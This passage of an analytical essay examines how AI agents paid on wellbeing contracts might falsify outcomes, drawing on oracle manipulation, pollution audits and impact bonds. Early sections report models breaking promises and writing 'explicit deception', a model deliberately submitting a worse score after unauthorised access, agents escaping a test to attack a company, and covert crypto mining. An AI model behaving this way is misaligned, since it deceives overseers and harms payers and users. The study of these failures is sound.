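Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Training on documents gave the models these beliefs without stating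 them in the prompt, where a capable model might have recognised a test.

Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The researchers counted how often each one broke the promise to complete the task:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
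| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report. In one late run, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan was "explicit deception" and then went ahead with it.

The researchers ran the same experiment with harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader when its supposed preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Training changed the model's choices much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

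Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to the grader's preference. The average shift towards that preference rose from 33 points to 86 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because the tested versions had no safety training and learned their beliefs from fictional documents. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, where developers apply the strongest training. The models received no payment and never interacted with a real supervisor.

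The 9% figure is mildly encouraging for a wellbeing contract because the late version, which broke its promise in most runs, usually kept it after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An agent like this might therefore report honestly if honest reports earned more, but the payer would need to be able to tell which reports were honest.

### When every measurement agrees

Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that they all show a good result that didn't happen. In a wellbeing contract, an agent might influence a questionnaire, a relative's report and a phone record of how often the user goes out, so that an auditor would find no discrepancy between them.

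*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, introduced four text datasets for studying this problem. Each example includes several measurements of whether an event happened. When all the measurements are positive, the task is to tell whether the event really happened or the measurements were tampered with. Comparing the measurements doesn't help because they all agree, so a detector has to use something else, such as differences in how the AI model internally processes real and tampered cases.

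The Redwood researchers' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four sets of examples but still made many mistakes. The researchers had built the examples themselves. They recommended next training an AI agent that might actually tamper with the measurements and checking whether the methods detected the tampering.

Some later results suggest that examining models' internal activity can help. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic monitored this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represented tasks that were easy to cheat on differently from other tasks. Reducing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

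This is promising, but a sign that a model is considering its grader doesn't prove that any particular result is false, because a model can consider its grader and still do the work honestly. The payer would also need access to the model's internals, which the operator or its supplier controls.

Agents can also make a false result look ordinary. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A limit on implausible jumps would have stopped several of the price-feed thefts, but it would not stop an agent that keeps its false scores within the limit.

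The most extreme cases so far involve agents that went outside the test. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive its automatic scorer, according to Faisal. Some escaped and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that, in a separate test by the British institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. These conditions were unusual, but a wellbeing agent would also have access to the outside world, including the people whose answers determine the payment.

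### Agents that handle money

Researchers have also had AI agents run small businesses, scoring them by their bank balance. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. The research company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business for a year. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model promised a customer a refund that it never paid and coordinated prices with competitors. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do without that instruction.

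Agents with real cryptocurrency have mostly got into trouble by accident. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent that sent somebody $450,000 worth of tokens instead of a $100 tip, and another that an attacker tricked into sending $100,000. Two other examples in the paper are closer to manipulation. An agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke cryptocurrency it held, which helped raise the value of its holding to more than $1 million. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

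Marino and Juels argue that smart contracts could become a frequent target of reward hacking, because money is a shortcut to many other goals. They add that blockchain payments are very hard to reverse and that the recipient may be anonymous. Their paper is an argument about risks, and a handful of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is.

If a wellbeing contract is also a smart contract, an agent could attack the program instead of the measurement. AI models have become good at such attacks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that people had successfully attacked between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models successfully attacked 207 of them (51%) in simulation, though some of the original attacks were public before the models' training ended, which inflates the figure. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a benchmark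 of 120 flaws from professional audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on its attack tasks, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, released six months earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since then, so today's scores are probably higher. All of these results measure how well models carry out attacks that researchers ask for, so they don't show how often an agent would attack the party paying it. But given these results, a payer can no longer assume that finding a flaw takes a rare human expert, and the cost of corruption for a badly written contract may now be little more than the cost of running a model.

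### Who is doing the cheating?

An AI agent might produce a false wellbeing score because it wants the payment, because of habits it learned in training, or because an operator told it to cheat. The cause matters because a fine deters only those who care about losing money.

There is little evidence that current agents want money for themselves. The most suggestive case is the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, but it is a single incident and the agent may not have been motivated by money. In the cheating tests, the agents had nothing to gain beyond completing the task.

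The evidence for trained habits is much better. Williams and colleagues watched manipulation develop as they rewarded it, and OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to a reward signal it had added. The o3 results suggest something more flexible than habit, because the late version changed its behaviour according to what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like that might start falsifying wellbeing scores as soon as it learned how a contract calculates the payment, even if nobody had trained it on those scores. Højmark and colleagues don't try to settle whether such a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

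Operators also influence how much agents cheat. Dreadnode's instructions removed about three-quarters of the cheating, and an operator that demanded results at any cost might get more cheating than one that just left those instructions out. Prosecutors already take this kind of pressure on human workers seriously, as the charges against C-Quest's executives show.

But an operator can also end up with a dishonest agent without intending to. Suppose an operator tests two versions of its assistant. The first raises measured life satisfaction by 0.3 points, all of it real. The second raises it by 0.5 points, but only 0.2 of that is real, and the rest comes from talking users into higher ratings. With 10,000 users, the first version earns a bonus of $15,000 a month and the second earns $25,000. The operator sees only the totals and launches the second version, much as OpenAI launched the flattering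 GPT-4o after good results with users. I think this is the most likely way for a wellbeing contract to go wrong, and a rule that penalises only deliberate fraud would not cover it.

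## Which protections for data feeds have held up, and would they work for wellbeing?

People who run price feeds have tried many protections, and a wellbeing contract could borrow most of them. But wellbeing feeds differ from price feeds in ways that make some protections easier to use and others much weaker.

| | Price feed | Wellbeing feed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the true value changes | Within seconds | Usually over weeks or months |
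| Who profits from correcting a false reading | Any trader | Usually nobody |
| Where a second opinion comes from | Another market | Often the same person, asked in another way |
| How someone can falsify it | By trading, hacking or misreporting | By hacking, misreporting, or persuading or paying the person |
| Who can check it | Anyone with market data | Only people allowed to see private records |

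Flash loans don't threaten wellbeing measures, because an attacker can't borrow contented users for a single transaction as they could borrow money. The lack of traders matters more, because traders make money by correcting a wrong price, but nobody earns anything by pointing out a false life satisfaction score unless the payer arranges a reward.

### Did the protections cause losses to fall?

According to Immunefi, losses from flash-loan price manipulation and related attacks fell by more than 98% between 2022 and 2025. Total DeFi losses fell by 74%. If losses from these attacks had fallen by the same percentage, they would still have been about $130 million in 2025, so a general improvement in security can't fully explain the drop.

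Better feeds may account for much of the difference. But attackers may have found it more profitable to exploit flaws in program logic, and lenders may have stopped accepting the tokens that were easiest to manipulate. Lists of incidents can't separate these causes. Gattermayer and Kalivoda (2026) collected 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*. They warn that such a list can't show how well a safeguard works, because it leaves out the services that nobody successfully attacked.

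Polymarket's change to a single rule is more informative. When it began settling its five-minute Bitcoin bets on a 60-second average price, late attempts to move the price lost nearly all their effect and the extra late trading stopped. This is the best evidence from real use for any protection discussed here.

### Averaging over time

A time-weighted average counts each price in proportion to how long it lasted. Suppose a token trades at $10, and someone pushes it to $100 for one minute of an hour. A contract that reads the spot price during that minute gets $100, but the hourly average is only:

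(59 × $10 + 1 × $100) / 60 = $11.50

The attacker would have to hold the price at $610 for the whole minute to raise the average to $20. A price that exists only within a flash-loan transaction lasts no time, so it doesn't affect the average.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the readings and takes a root, further reduces the effect of a single high reading, giving $10.39 in this example. The security company ChainSecurity says this makes the third version of the exchange Uniswap much harder to manipulate than the second within a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. An attacker who controls several blocks can still repeat the manipulation.

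The averaging period has to be long enough. *ACon²* (2022) attributes a theft from the lending service Inverse Finance to too short a period. *TWAP Oracle Attacks* (Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer, 2022) found that manipulating an average could be far cheaper than people had assumed, especially if the attacker colluded with someone who produced two blocks in a row, because other traders then have no chance to correct the price. Ethereum's new way of choosing block producers made such runs more likely, according to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a post on a research forum. The post adds that the lending service Euler moved several markets from time-weighted averages to Chainlink.

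Averaging a price over a longer period makes it harder to manipulate but leaves the contract with an older price. To reduce this trade-off, *Ormer* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the median price over a period instead of the mean. In tests on 4.13 million past prices, the method was 75% better at resisting manipulation than a time-weighted average, by the paper's own measure, and it lagged the market about half as much.

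An old reading matters much less for wellbeing, because few people's lives change so fast that a yearly average would mislead the payer. One unusual month also has little effect on that average. If a user scores 6 in eleven months and 9 in the other, the average is 6.25. ACCESS could use averaging too. For the patient whose depression score is 17 for three quarters and then 9, the last reading shows an 8-point fall, which meets the 5-point target, but the average of the last two readings shows a fall of only 4. However, someone who really recovered in the final quarter would also miss the target.

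Averaging still can't remove a steady bias, such as half a point that an assistant talks its users into adding to every answer.

### How many sources must someone corrupt?

A median is the middle value when the readings are in order. Suppose five sources are reporting $10, and an attacker gets two of them to report $1,000 instead. The mean jumps to $406, but the median stays at $10. If the attacker corrupts a third source, the median becomes $1,000. With nine sources, the attacker would have to corrupt five.

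This makes medians sound better than means in every case, but they aren't. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculated the cost of moving prices in pools that use the x × y = k formula. To multiply a pool's price by r, an attacker must lose:

cost = y(√r + 1/√r − 2)

Here y is the amount of money on one side of the pool, and the cost is what the attacker overpays compared with the true price. (Someone who can reverse the trade before anyone else acts, as in a flash-loan attack, avoids most of it.) If a contract gives equal weight to five separate pools with $1 million each on the dollar side, the formula gives these costs:

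| Size of the false rise | Cost of moving the mean | Cost of moving the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About $11,400, using all five pools | About $6,800, using three |
| 100 times | About $20.3 million, almost all in one pool | $24.3 million, using three |

The median resists absurd prices better than the mean, which an attacker can distort by pushing one pool to an extreme. But the mean is harder to shift by a small amount, because the attacker has to move more pools.

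Small changes are more dangerous than large ones in a wellbeing contract. A life satisfaction scale that stops at 10 rules out a report of 1,000, and a rise of 0.3 points attracts less attention than a rise of 3.

Medians also depend on independent sources. The bZx attacker moved both of bZx's sources, and traders on Binance could move Chainlink's median. Müller and colleagues show that if traders instantly close every price gap between pools, all the pools end at the same price, so the choice between mean and median makes no difference and only the total money in the pools matters.

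Something similar could happen with a questionnaire, a chatbot interview and a phone call that all rely on the same person's answers. If the assistant has changed how the user talks about life, the three results will probably agree. A sister or a doctor is more independent, but knows about different parts of the user's life. It's hard to say what the median of a life satisfaction score, a sister's opinion and a count of evenings out would mean.

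A payer could instead use the median improvement across users. In the earlier example, an assistant raised the average by 0.1 points by talking 200 of its 10,000 users into reporting 5 extra points. That would barely change the median. But using the median would also remove much of the reward for helping a small group of very unhappy people, since even a huge improvement in their lives would hardly affect it.

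### Limits on sudden changes

Many of the worst false prices were obviously wrong, such as the trillionfold rise at Bonzo Lend. A contract can stop these by rejecting any reading too far from the last one. *SecPLF* (Arora, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a lender record each asset's last price and update time, and set the limit on price changes at the smallest distortion that would make an attack profitable.

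Lenders have such a limit. If borrowers must deposit $150 of collateral for every $100 they borrow, the collateral is still worth more than the loan when its reported price is 20% too high. Borrowers profit from abandoning it only when the price is more than 50% too high. Arora and colleagues tested their method on about three years of market prices, which helps set the limits but doesn't show how real attackers would respond.

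The assistant's contract has no such safe range, because it pays for every fraction of a point. A false rise of 0.2 points earns the operator $10,000 a month. Limiting changes to 0.2 points a month would slow falsification, but an agent could still add a full point over five months.

A limit can also reject accurate data. According to *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025), a restricted feed may fail to follow a real, sudden change in price. This is serious for a lender in a market crash, but a wellbeing payer can hold the money while somebody investigates.

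*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers, automatic rules that slow or stop activity when something looks wrong. They would start with small measures, such as limiting how often one agent can act, and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. In a simulation in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026), a set of protections that included averaging and a circuit breaker cut the price error from 55.56% to under 5%. This result is promising, but the simulation did not test the protections against people using real money to try to beat them.

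For wellbeing, a circuit breaker makes more sense on the average than on individual scores. One user's score can jump for a real reason, such as falling in love, but 10,000 users are unlikely to all have such a reason in the same month. If individual monthly changes typically vary by about 2 points, chance alone would move the average of 10,000 users by only about 0.02. A jump of 0.3 would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, such as a public holiday. A comparison group would help to identify such causes.

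### Caps on what one feed can pay out

A cap limits the damage a wrong feed can do. It would have helped at Nostra, but the attacker at Venus found a way around one.

Keeping money in separate places has a similar effect. The theft at Ostium didn't directly affect traders' collateral, which was in different contracts, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026).

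Lenders also leave a margin between a loan and the value of its collateral, which lets them survive a moderately wrong price. *Analysis of DeFi Oracles*, a Bank of Canada discussion paper by Deng, Beillahi and colleagues (2024), tested whether these margins were large enough. With typical settings, the lending services Compound and Aave could tolerate price errors of 17% and 8%, respectively. On the most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022, the price of ETH deviated by up to 13.9% on Chainlink and 42% on Uniswap. Six of the seven services compared had inadequate safeguards at least some of the time.

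Caps suit wellbeing contracts better than almost any other protection, because they work even if nobody can tell which scores are false. Suppose again that it costs an operator $200,000 to corrupt the average. If the payer caps the total bonus at $150,000 until it has checked the results, the attack loses money however many users the operator has. The cap must cover every contract that uses the same average, or the operator could collect $150,000 from each of ten payers.

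A cap weakens the incentive to help. ACCESS already has this problem, since a company earns nothing for further successes once half of its patients have succeeded. A payer could raise the cap as it gains better evidence about an operator, but the operator might then behave well only until the cap was high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

### Deposits that a dishonest reporter loses

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an AI agent put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, a smart contract would send the deposit to an insurance pool or to whoever was harmed. Because the deposit is paid in advance, an operator can't avoid the penalty by going bankrupt, as it could with a fine.

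The record is poor where reporters had little to lose, as at BonqDAO and in UMA votes by people with large bets. But a deposit large enough to deter attacks may cost too much. In the earlier example, where an attack is worth $500,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed $5 million. At 8% interest, tying up that money costs $400,000 a year. Better checking lowers the cost. If the payer detects half of all attacks, a $1 million deposit is enough and costs $80,000 a year.

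Deposits also require somebody to prove that a report was false. Somebody could use records to prove that an operator invented a user, but it is much harder to prove that an assistant talked a real user into a better score. If honest operators have even a 2% yearly chance of wrongly losing a $5 million deposit, they would lose $100,000 a year on average, and many would refuse to sign.

### Waiting, and letting people object

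A delay gives people time to challenge a false reading before any money moves, and it would probably have prevented the BonqDAO theft. But delays have a mixed record for lenders. Deng and colleagues simulated a one-hour delay like the one used by MakerDAO, another lending service. At one moment in their data, the delay cut the price error from 12.6% to 7.8%. In another period, it raised the largest error from 3.3% to 15.3% because market prices changed during the delay. Five of the services could not tolerate an error that large.

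Wellbeing contracts can avoid most of this cost by delaying payment. ACCESS already withholds half of its payments until the patient's year is over. Honest operators would have to wait for their money, but they could borrow against it or use the working capital financing that Klingefjord and Edelman propose for market intermediaries.

It's harder to find anyone to object to a wellbeing score than to a prediction market's answer. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5% of the answers proposed to UMA. In prediction markets, a low rate is fairly reassuring because people who bet the other way have money at stake and can see the evidence. In a wellbeing contract, it might mean only that nobody checked. A user who has taken money for a good score won't object, and neither will one who believes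 the assistant's flattering account of their life.

Employees, relatives and competing operators could also have a right to object. Employees may know most about what the operator did, but competitors would gain from false accusations, and few users would want any of these people to read their answers. So the payer would probably have to arrange its own checks during the waiting period.

### Does it help to know who sent the reading?

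Some feeds accept reports only from an approved list. This excludes strangers like the BonqDAO attacker and makes it clear who is responsible for an error. According to Kota, Kalshi goes further and settles bets itself. Its staff check each result against sources named in advance, such as official statistics, and a committee decides unclear cases. Everyone then has to trust one company, and its staff can handle only a limited number of questions.

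Approved reporters can still make mistakes, as Pragma did when it sent wrong prices to Vesu, and attackers can break into their systems. At Ostium, the thief compromised the systems outside the blockchain that supplied prices and made false reports look valid. Good reporters may also have little interest in small markets. *ACon²* points out that Chainlink offered no feed for the minor coin in the Inverse Finance theft. For a contract covering, say, 300 carers in one town, it might be similarly hard to find an independent organisation to interview them.

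A digital signature is a code that shows who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. It protects a feed only if the sender keeps the signing key safe and the receiving program checks the signature properly. Bonzo Lend's verifier did not check it properly. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who forged a price update to make a small amount of collateral look worth billions of dollars, then borrowed against it.

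Secure hardware can protect the step before signing. Xiong and colleagues suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs a program so that even the machine's owner can't easily interfere. This makes it much harder for an operator to replace real readings with invented ones, but it can't detect tampering with the thing being measured. If someone did heat the air around the Paris temperature sensor, secure hardware would still have signed the wrong temperature.

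The same would be true of a blood pressure cuff on a healthy friend's arm, or a questionnaire a user filled in after a week of coaching. Signed readings are still useful, because inventing users or editing their answers is probably the easiest way to falsify wellbeing data on a large scale. Secure hardware could also help protect privacy by calculating the average score without revealing individual answers.

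### Could an AI judge decide?

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2025, proposes AI judges for work that an ordinary program can't assess. The judge would receive the agent's work and the contract's terms and return a pass or a fail, and the smart contract would pay only for a pass. The researchers add that independent bodies should provide the judges, test them strictly and protect them from manipulation.

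Kota tested something close to this on 1,189 questions from Kalshi whose answers were already known. Three language models from different companies received the same search results and had to decide what had happened:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.1% |

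Adding judges barely helped because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time.

Debate made things worse, which Kota attributes to models giving up the right answer after reading a confident wrong argument. This is worrying for a contract in which one side employs a persuasive AI agent.

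The models did much better on the 47% of questions where all three agreed and were most confident, getting 97.9% of them right. A payer could let AI judges settle clear cases and send the rest to people. With 10,000 users and the same rates, the judges would settle 4,700 cases, about 100 of them wrongly, and people would have to examine the other 5,300.

Accuracy ranged from 93% on questions about sports to 58% on questions about companies, even though these questions were easier than judging wellbeing because they had known answers and nobody was trying to deceive the judges. Newer models would very likely score higher, so these percentages matter less than the overlap in mistakes.

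*Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, from Gensyn, a company developing such a system, proposes a way to stop large token holders from deciding disputes. An AI model would give the first answer, and the operators would lock the model and its instructions before betting began. Token holders could overturn the answer only with a large majority. Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 95% of the votes if the AI is wrong 5% of the time.

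Overturning the AI's answer would then take 95% of the votes, whether the answer is right or wrong, so someone with just over 5% could block the correction of an error. Gensyn accepts this because it expects such errors to be rare, and it assumes in its calculation that nobody with money at stake can influence the AI's answer.

That assumption is reasonable for a question about rain if the AI judge consults several weather services. In a wellbeing contract, the judge would probably read conversations between the user and the assistant, and the assistant writes half of every conversation. The assistant could learn which topics lead to good verdicts and steer users towards them, without hacking the judge or giving it secret instructions. Committing to a judge in advance would make this easier, because the assistant would have longer to learn what works.

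Gensyn also acknowledges that its method assumes there is a true answer to find, which is doubtful for questions such as whether Zelensky wore a suit. The threshold depends on knowing how often the AI is wrong. Kota could measure this because Kalshi had already settled the questions, but nobody has a set of known correct answers about loneliness to check the AI against.

AI judges may be more useful for finding suspicious conversations than for deciding whether someone's life has improved. UMA's AI system costs about half a cent per question, according to Kota. Even if reading a user's conversations cost a hundred times as much, the payer could check all 10,000 users for $5,000. An AI judge that found an assistant coaching a user before a questionnaire could quote the passage, and a person could confirm it in a minute. The user would first have to agree to let someone read it.

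## Which ways of verifying human outcomes have held up?

Checking a doubtful report about a factory, a clinic or a household usually means sending someone to measure again. Regulators and aid funders have tried several ways of doing this, and for a few of these methods there is good evidence of how much the reports improved.

### Who hires the auditor?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

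*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that this worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements and made up the readings.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, four things changed:

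- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. These repeats are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

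The researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good. Only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. It didn't end false reporting, since 39% of the particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where they had the new incentives, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

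Factory emissions also fell by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that Duflo and her co-authors belong to. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Accurate readings probably changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% where a factory exceeded it tenfold.

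Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at around $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began. They also warn that over a longer period auditors might start colluding with the people who check them.

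Gujarat adopted much of the design across the state in 2015, with software that assigns the auditors. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, copy only part of it, requiring random assignment but leaving the fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. If the factory pays, a randomly assigned auditor may still have a reason to report in its favor.

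A wellbeing contract could use all of these measures. The payer would assign interviewers at random, pay them from a fund the provider doesn't control, and have someone else repeat a share of the interviews. In the earlier example of an assistant that coached 200 of its 10,000 users, repeating 300 randomly chosen interviews would almost certainly reach at least one of the 200.

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a chimney's emissions don't depend on who measures them. They should also work well against invented users, altered forms and lazy interviewers, but poorly against persuasion, because a persuaded user will probably tell the second interviewer the same thing as the first.

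### Replacing people with instruments

China's government tried to take people out of air pollution reporting. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, which came to include air quality, and their own bureaus collected the pollution data. Nobody validated the figures before the central government received them, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, monitoring stations switched, city by city, to sending their readings straight to the central government, which published them every hour.

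In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) from just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. Reported PM10 rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the switch, and stayed higher.

Satellite measurements showed no jump on those dates, so the air hadn't suddenly become dirtier. The stations also kept the same instruments and method for PM10. Many cities had most likely been under-reporting. When Greenstone and colleagues examined 74 cities separately, they found clear signs of it in 33, more often in poorer and more polluted ones. The government expected the upgrade to cost more than 2 billion yuan, but most of that was for equipment to measure pollutants the stations hadn't covered before.

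Automation made it harder to change the numbers, so some people interfered with the machines. In early 2016 a group in Xi'an, China, got hold of the key and password to an air-monitoring station and stuffed its sampling equipment with cotton yarn, according to a court summary on InforMEA, a portal for environmental law. Two of them deleted security footage. At one point the station's PM10 reading fell by 41% in three hours while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14%. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit, and in 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

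The centre caught them because it could compare one station with its neighbours, but by then the false readings had already gone into national rankings of 74 cities. The city didn't control the station, which an outside company maintained for the environment ministry, but that hadn't been enough to protect it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a study of China's monitoring system, describes how the central government extended this kind of arrangement in 2016 by moving control of data collection from cities to outside operators. China tightened the rules again in January 2026, when a regulation introducing penalties for falsifying data and interfering with monitoring took effect, according to Climate Cooperation China.

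Cities also improved their readings legally, by cleaning the air around the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that after automation, pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas further away. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) adds that the effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found 121 official documents from 72 cities that set out measures near monitors, such as dust suppression and traffic restrictions.

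Every reading in such a city could be accurate and still be misleading about the air most residents breathe. A wellbeing provider could get a similarly misleading score by being especially attentive during the two weeks that a depression questionnaire covers. Measuring at unpredictable times would help, just as moving an air monitor without notice would.

### Paying on an outside survey

Gavi's early vaccination scheme paid governments based on their own vaccination counts, and household surveys later supported only about half of the reported increase. The Salud Mesoamérica Initiative, a ten-year programme to improve the health of mothers and children in the poorest areas of seven Central American countries and the Mexican state of Chiapas, used outside measurement from the start. It ended in 2022. Its funders included the Gates Foundation, the Carlos Slim Health Institute and the Spanish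 government, according to the Maternal Health Task Force's *Results-Based Aid* (2015).

Funders and governments agreed on targets in advance, and a country received additional money if it met them. To determine whether it had, independent teams interviewed households, visited clinics and reviewed medical records. For the first round, researchers took baseline measurements at 365 health facilities and evaluated 368 in the same areas 18 to 24 months later (*Supply-side interventions to improve health*, 2018).

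Payment in this scheme didn't depend on national statistics, so a government gained nothing by inflating them. That is an advantage over paying first and checking later. But some of the evidence came from medical records, which the clinics write themselves, and a clinic that expected a visit could stock its shelves for that day.

An unpublished estimate, cited in a presentation from The George Institute (2021), suggests that the programme raised the share of births attended by qualified staff in Honduras by 12 percentage points. That estimate covers the whole package of payments, outside measurement and technical help, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the measurement. Nobody seems to have run the same programme using governments' own records, so it's unclear how much falsification the outside measurement prevented.

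The main drawback is cost. Surveying thousands of households in eight places every few years makes sense when the payments are large and go to governments. It would be much harder to justify for an AI assistant that earns a few dollars a month from each user, although the payer could survey a sample.

### Comparing with people who didn't get the service

An outside survey may accurately show that people are better off but not show why. Two impact bonds dealt with this by basing much of the payment on improvement beyond that of a randomly chosen control group. In an impact bond, investors pay for a charity's work in advance, and a donor repays them according to the results.

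Educate Girls, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, signs up girls who are out of school and sends volunteers to help teach in village schools. An investor put up $270,000, and a donor agreed to pay up to $422,000, according to a presentation by Brookings (2018). About 80% of the payment depended on how much children learned in Hindi, English and maths. The evaluation firm IDinsight tested children in the charity's villages and in similar villages chosen at random to go without the programme.

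By the end of the third year, children in the charity's villages had gained 8,940 more learning levels in total than those in the control villages, which was 160% of the target, according to IDinsight's *Educate Girls DIB Final Evaluation Report* (2018). A level is one step on a basic test, such as from reading words to reading a paragraph.

After two years the charity had reached only 50.3% of its learning target, according to *Educate Girls*, a case study by GO Lab, an Oxford research centre. The late surge that followed would look suspicious if the charity had tested the children itself. Separate evaluators and a control group make it easier to believe the charity's founder, who said the poor early results led the charity to redesign its curriculum and retrain its staff.

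The other 20% of the payment depended on enrolment, which the evaluators measured only before and after the programme. If more girls had started going to school for some other reason, such as a new road, the donor would have paid for that too.

The second bond paid Village Enterprise, a charity that helps people in extreme poverty in Kenya and Uganda start small businesses. IDinsight compared 241 villages that had the programme with 241 that didn't, and surveyed 9,888 households. It publicly registered its analysis plan in advance, so it couldn't choose a flattering method after seeing the data. Households in the programme villages consumed 6.3% more per month and had 5.8% more in net assets than those in the control villages, according to GO Lab's *Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond*. These gains triggered the maximum payment of $4,280,618, as IDinsight's *Village Enterprise DIB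 Evaluation Final Report* (2022) records.

The COVID-19 pandemic began partway through, but it affected both sets of villages, so the difference between them was still a fair estimate of what the programme achieved in those years. The pandemic could have ruined an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

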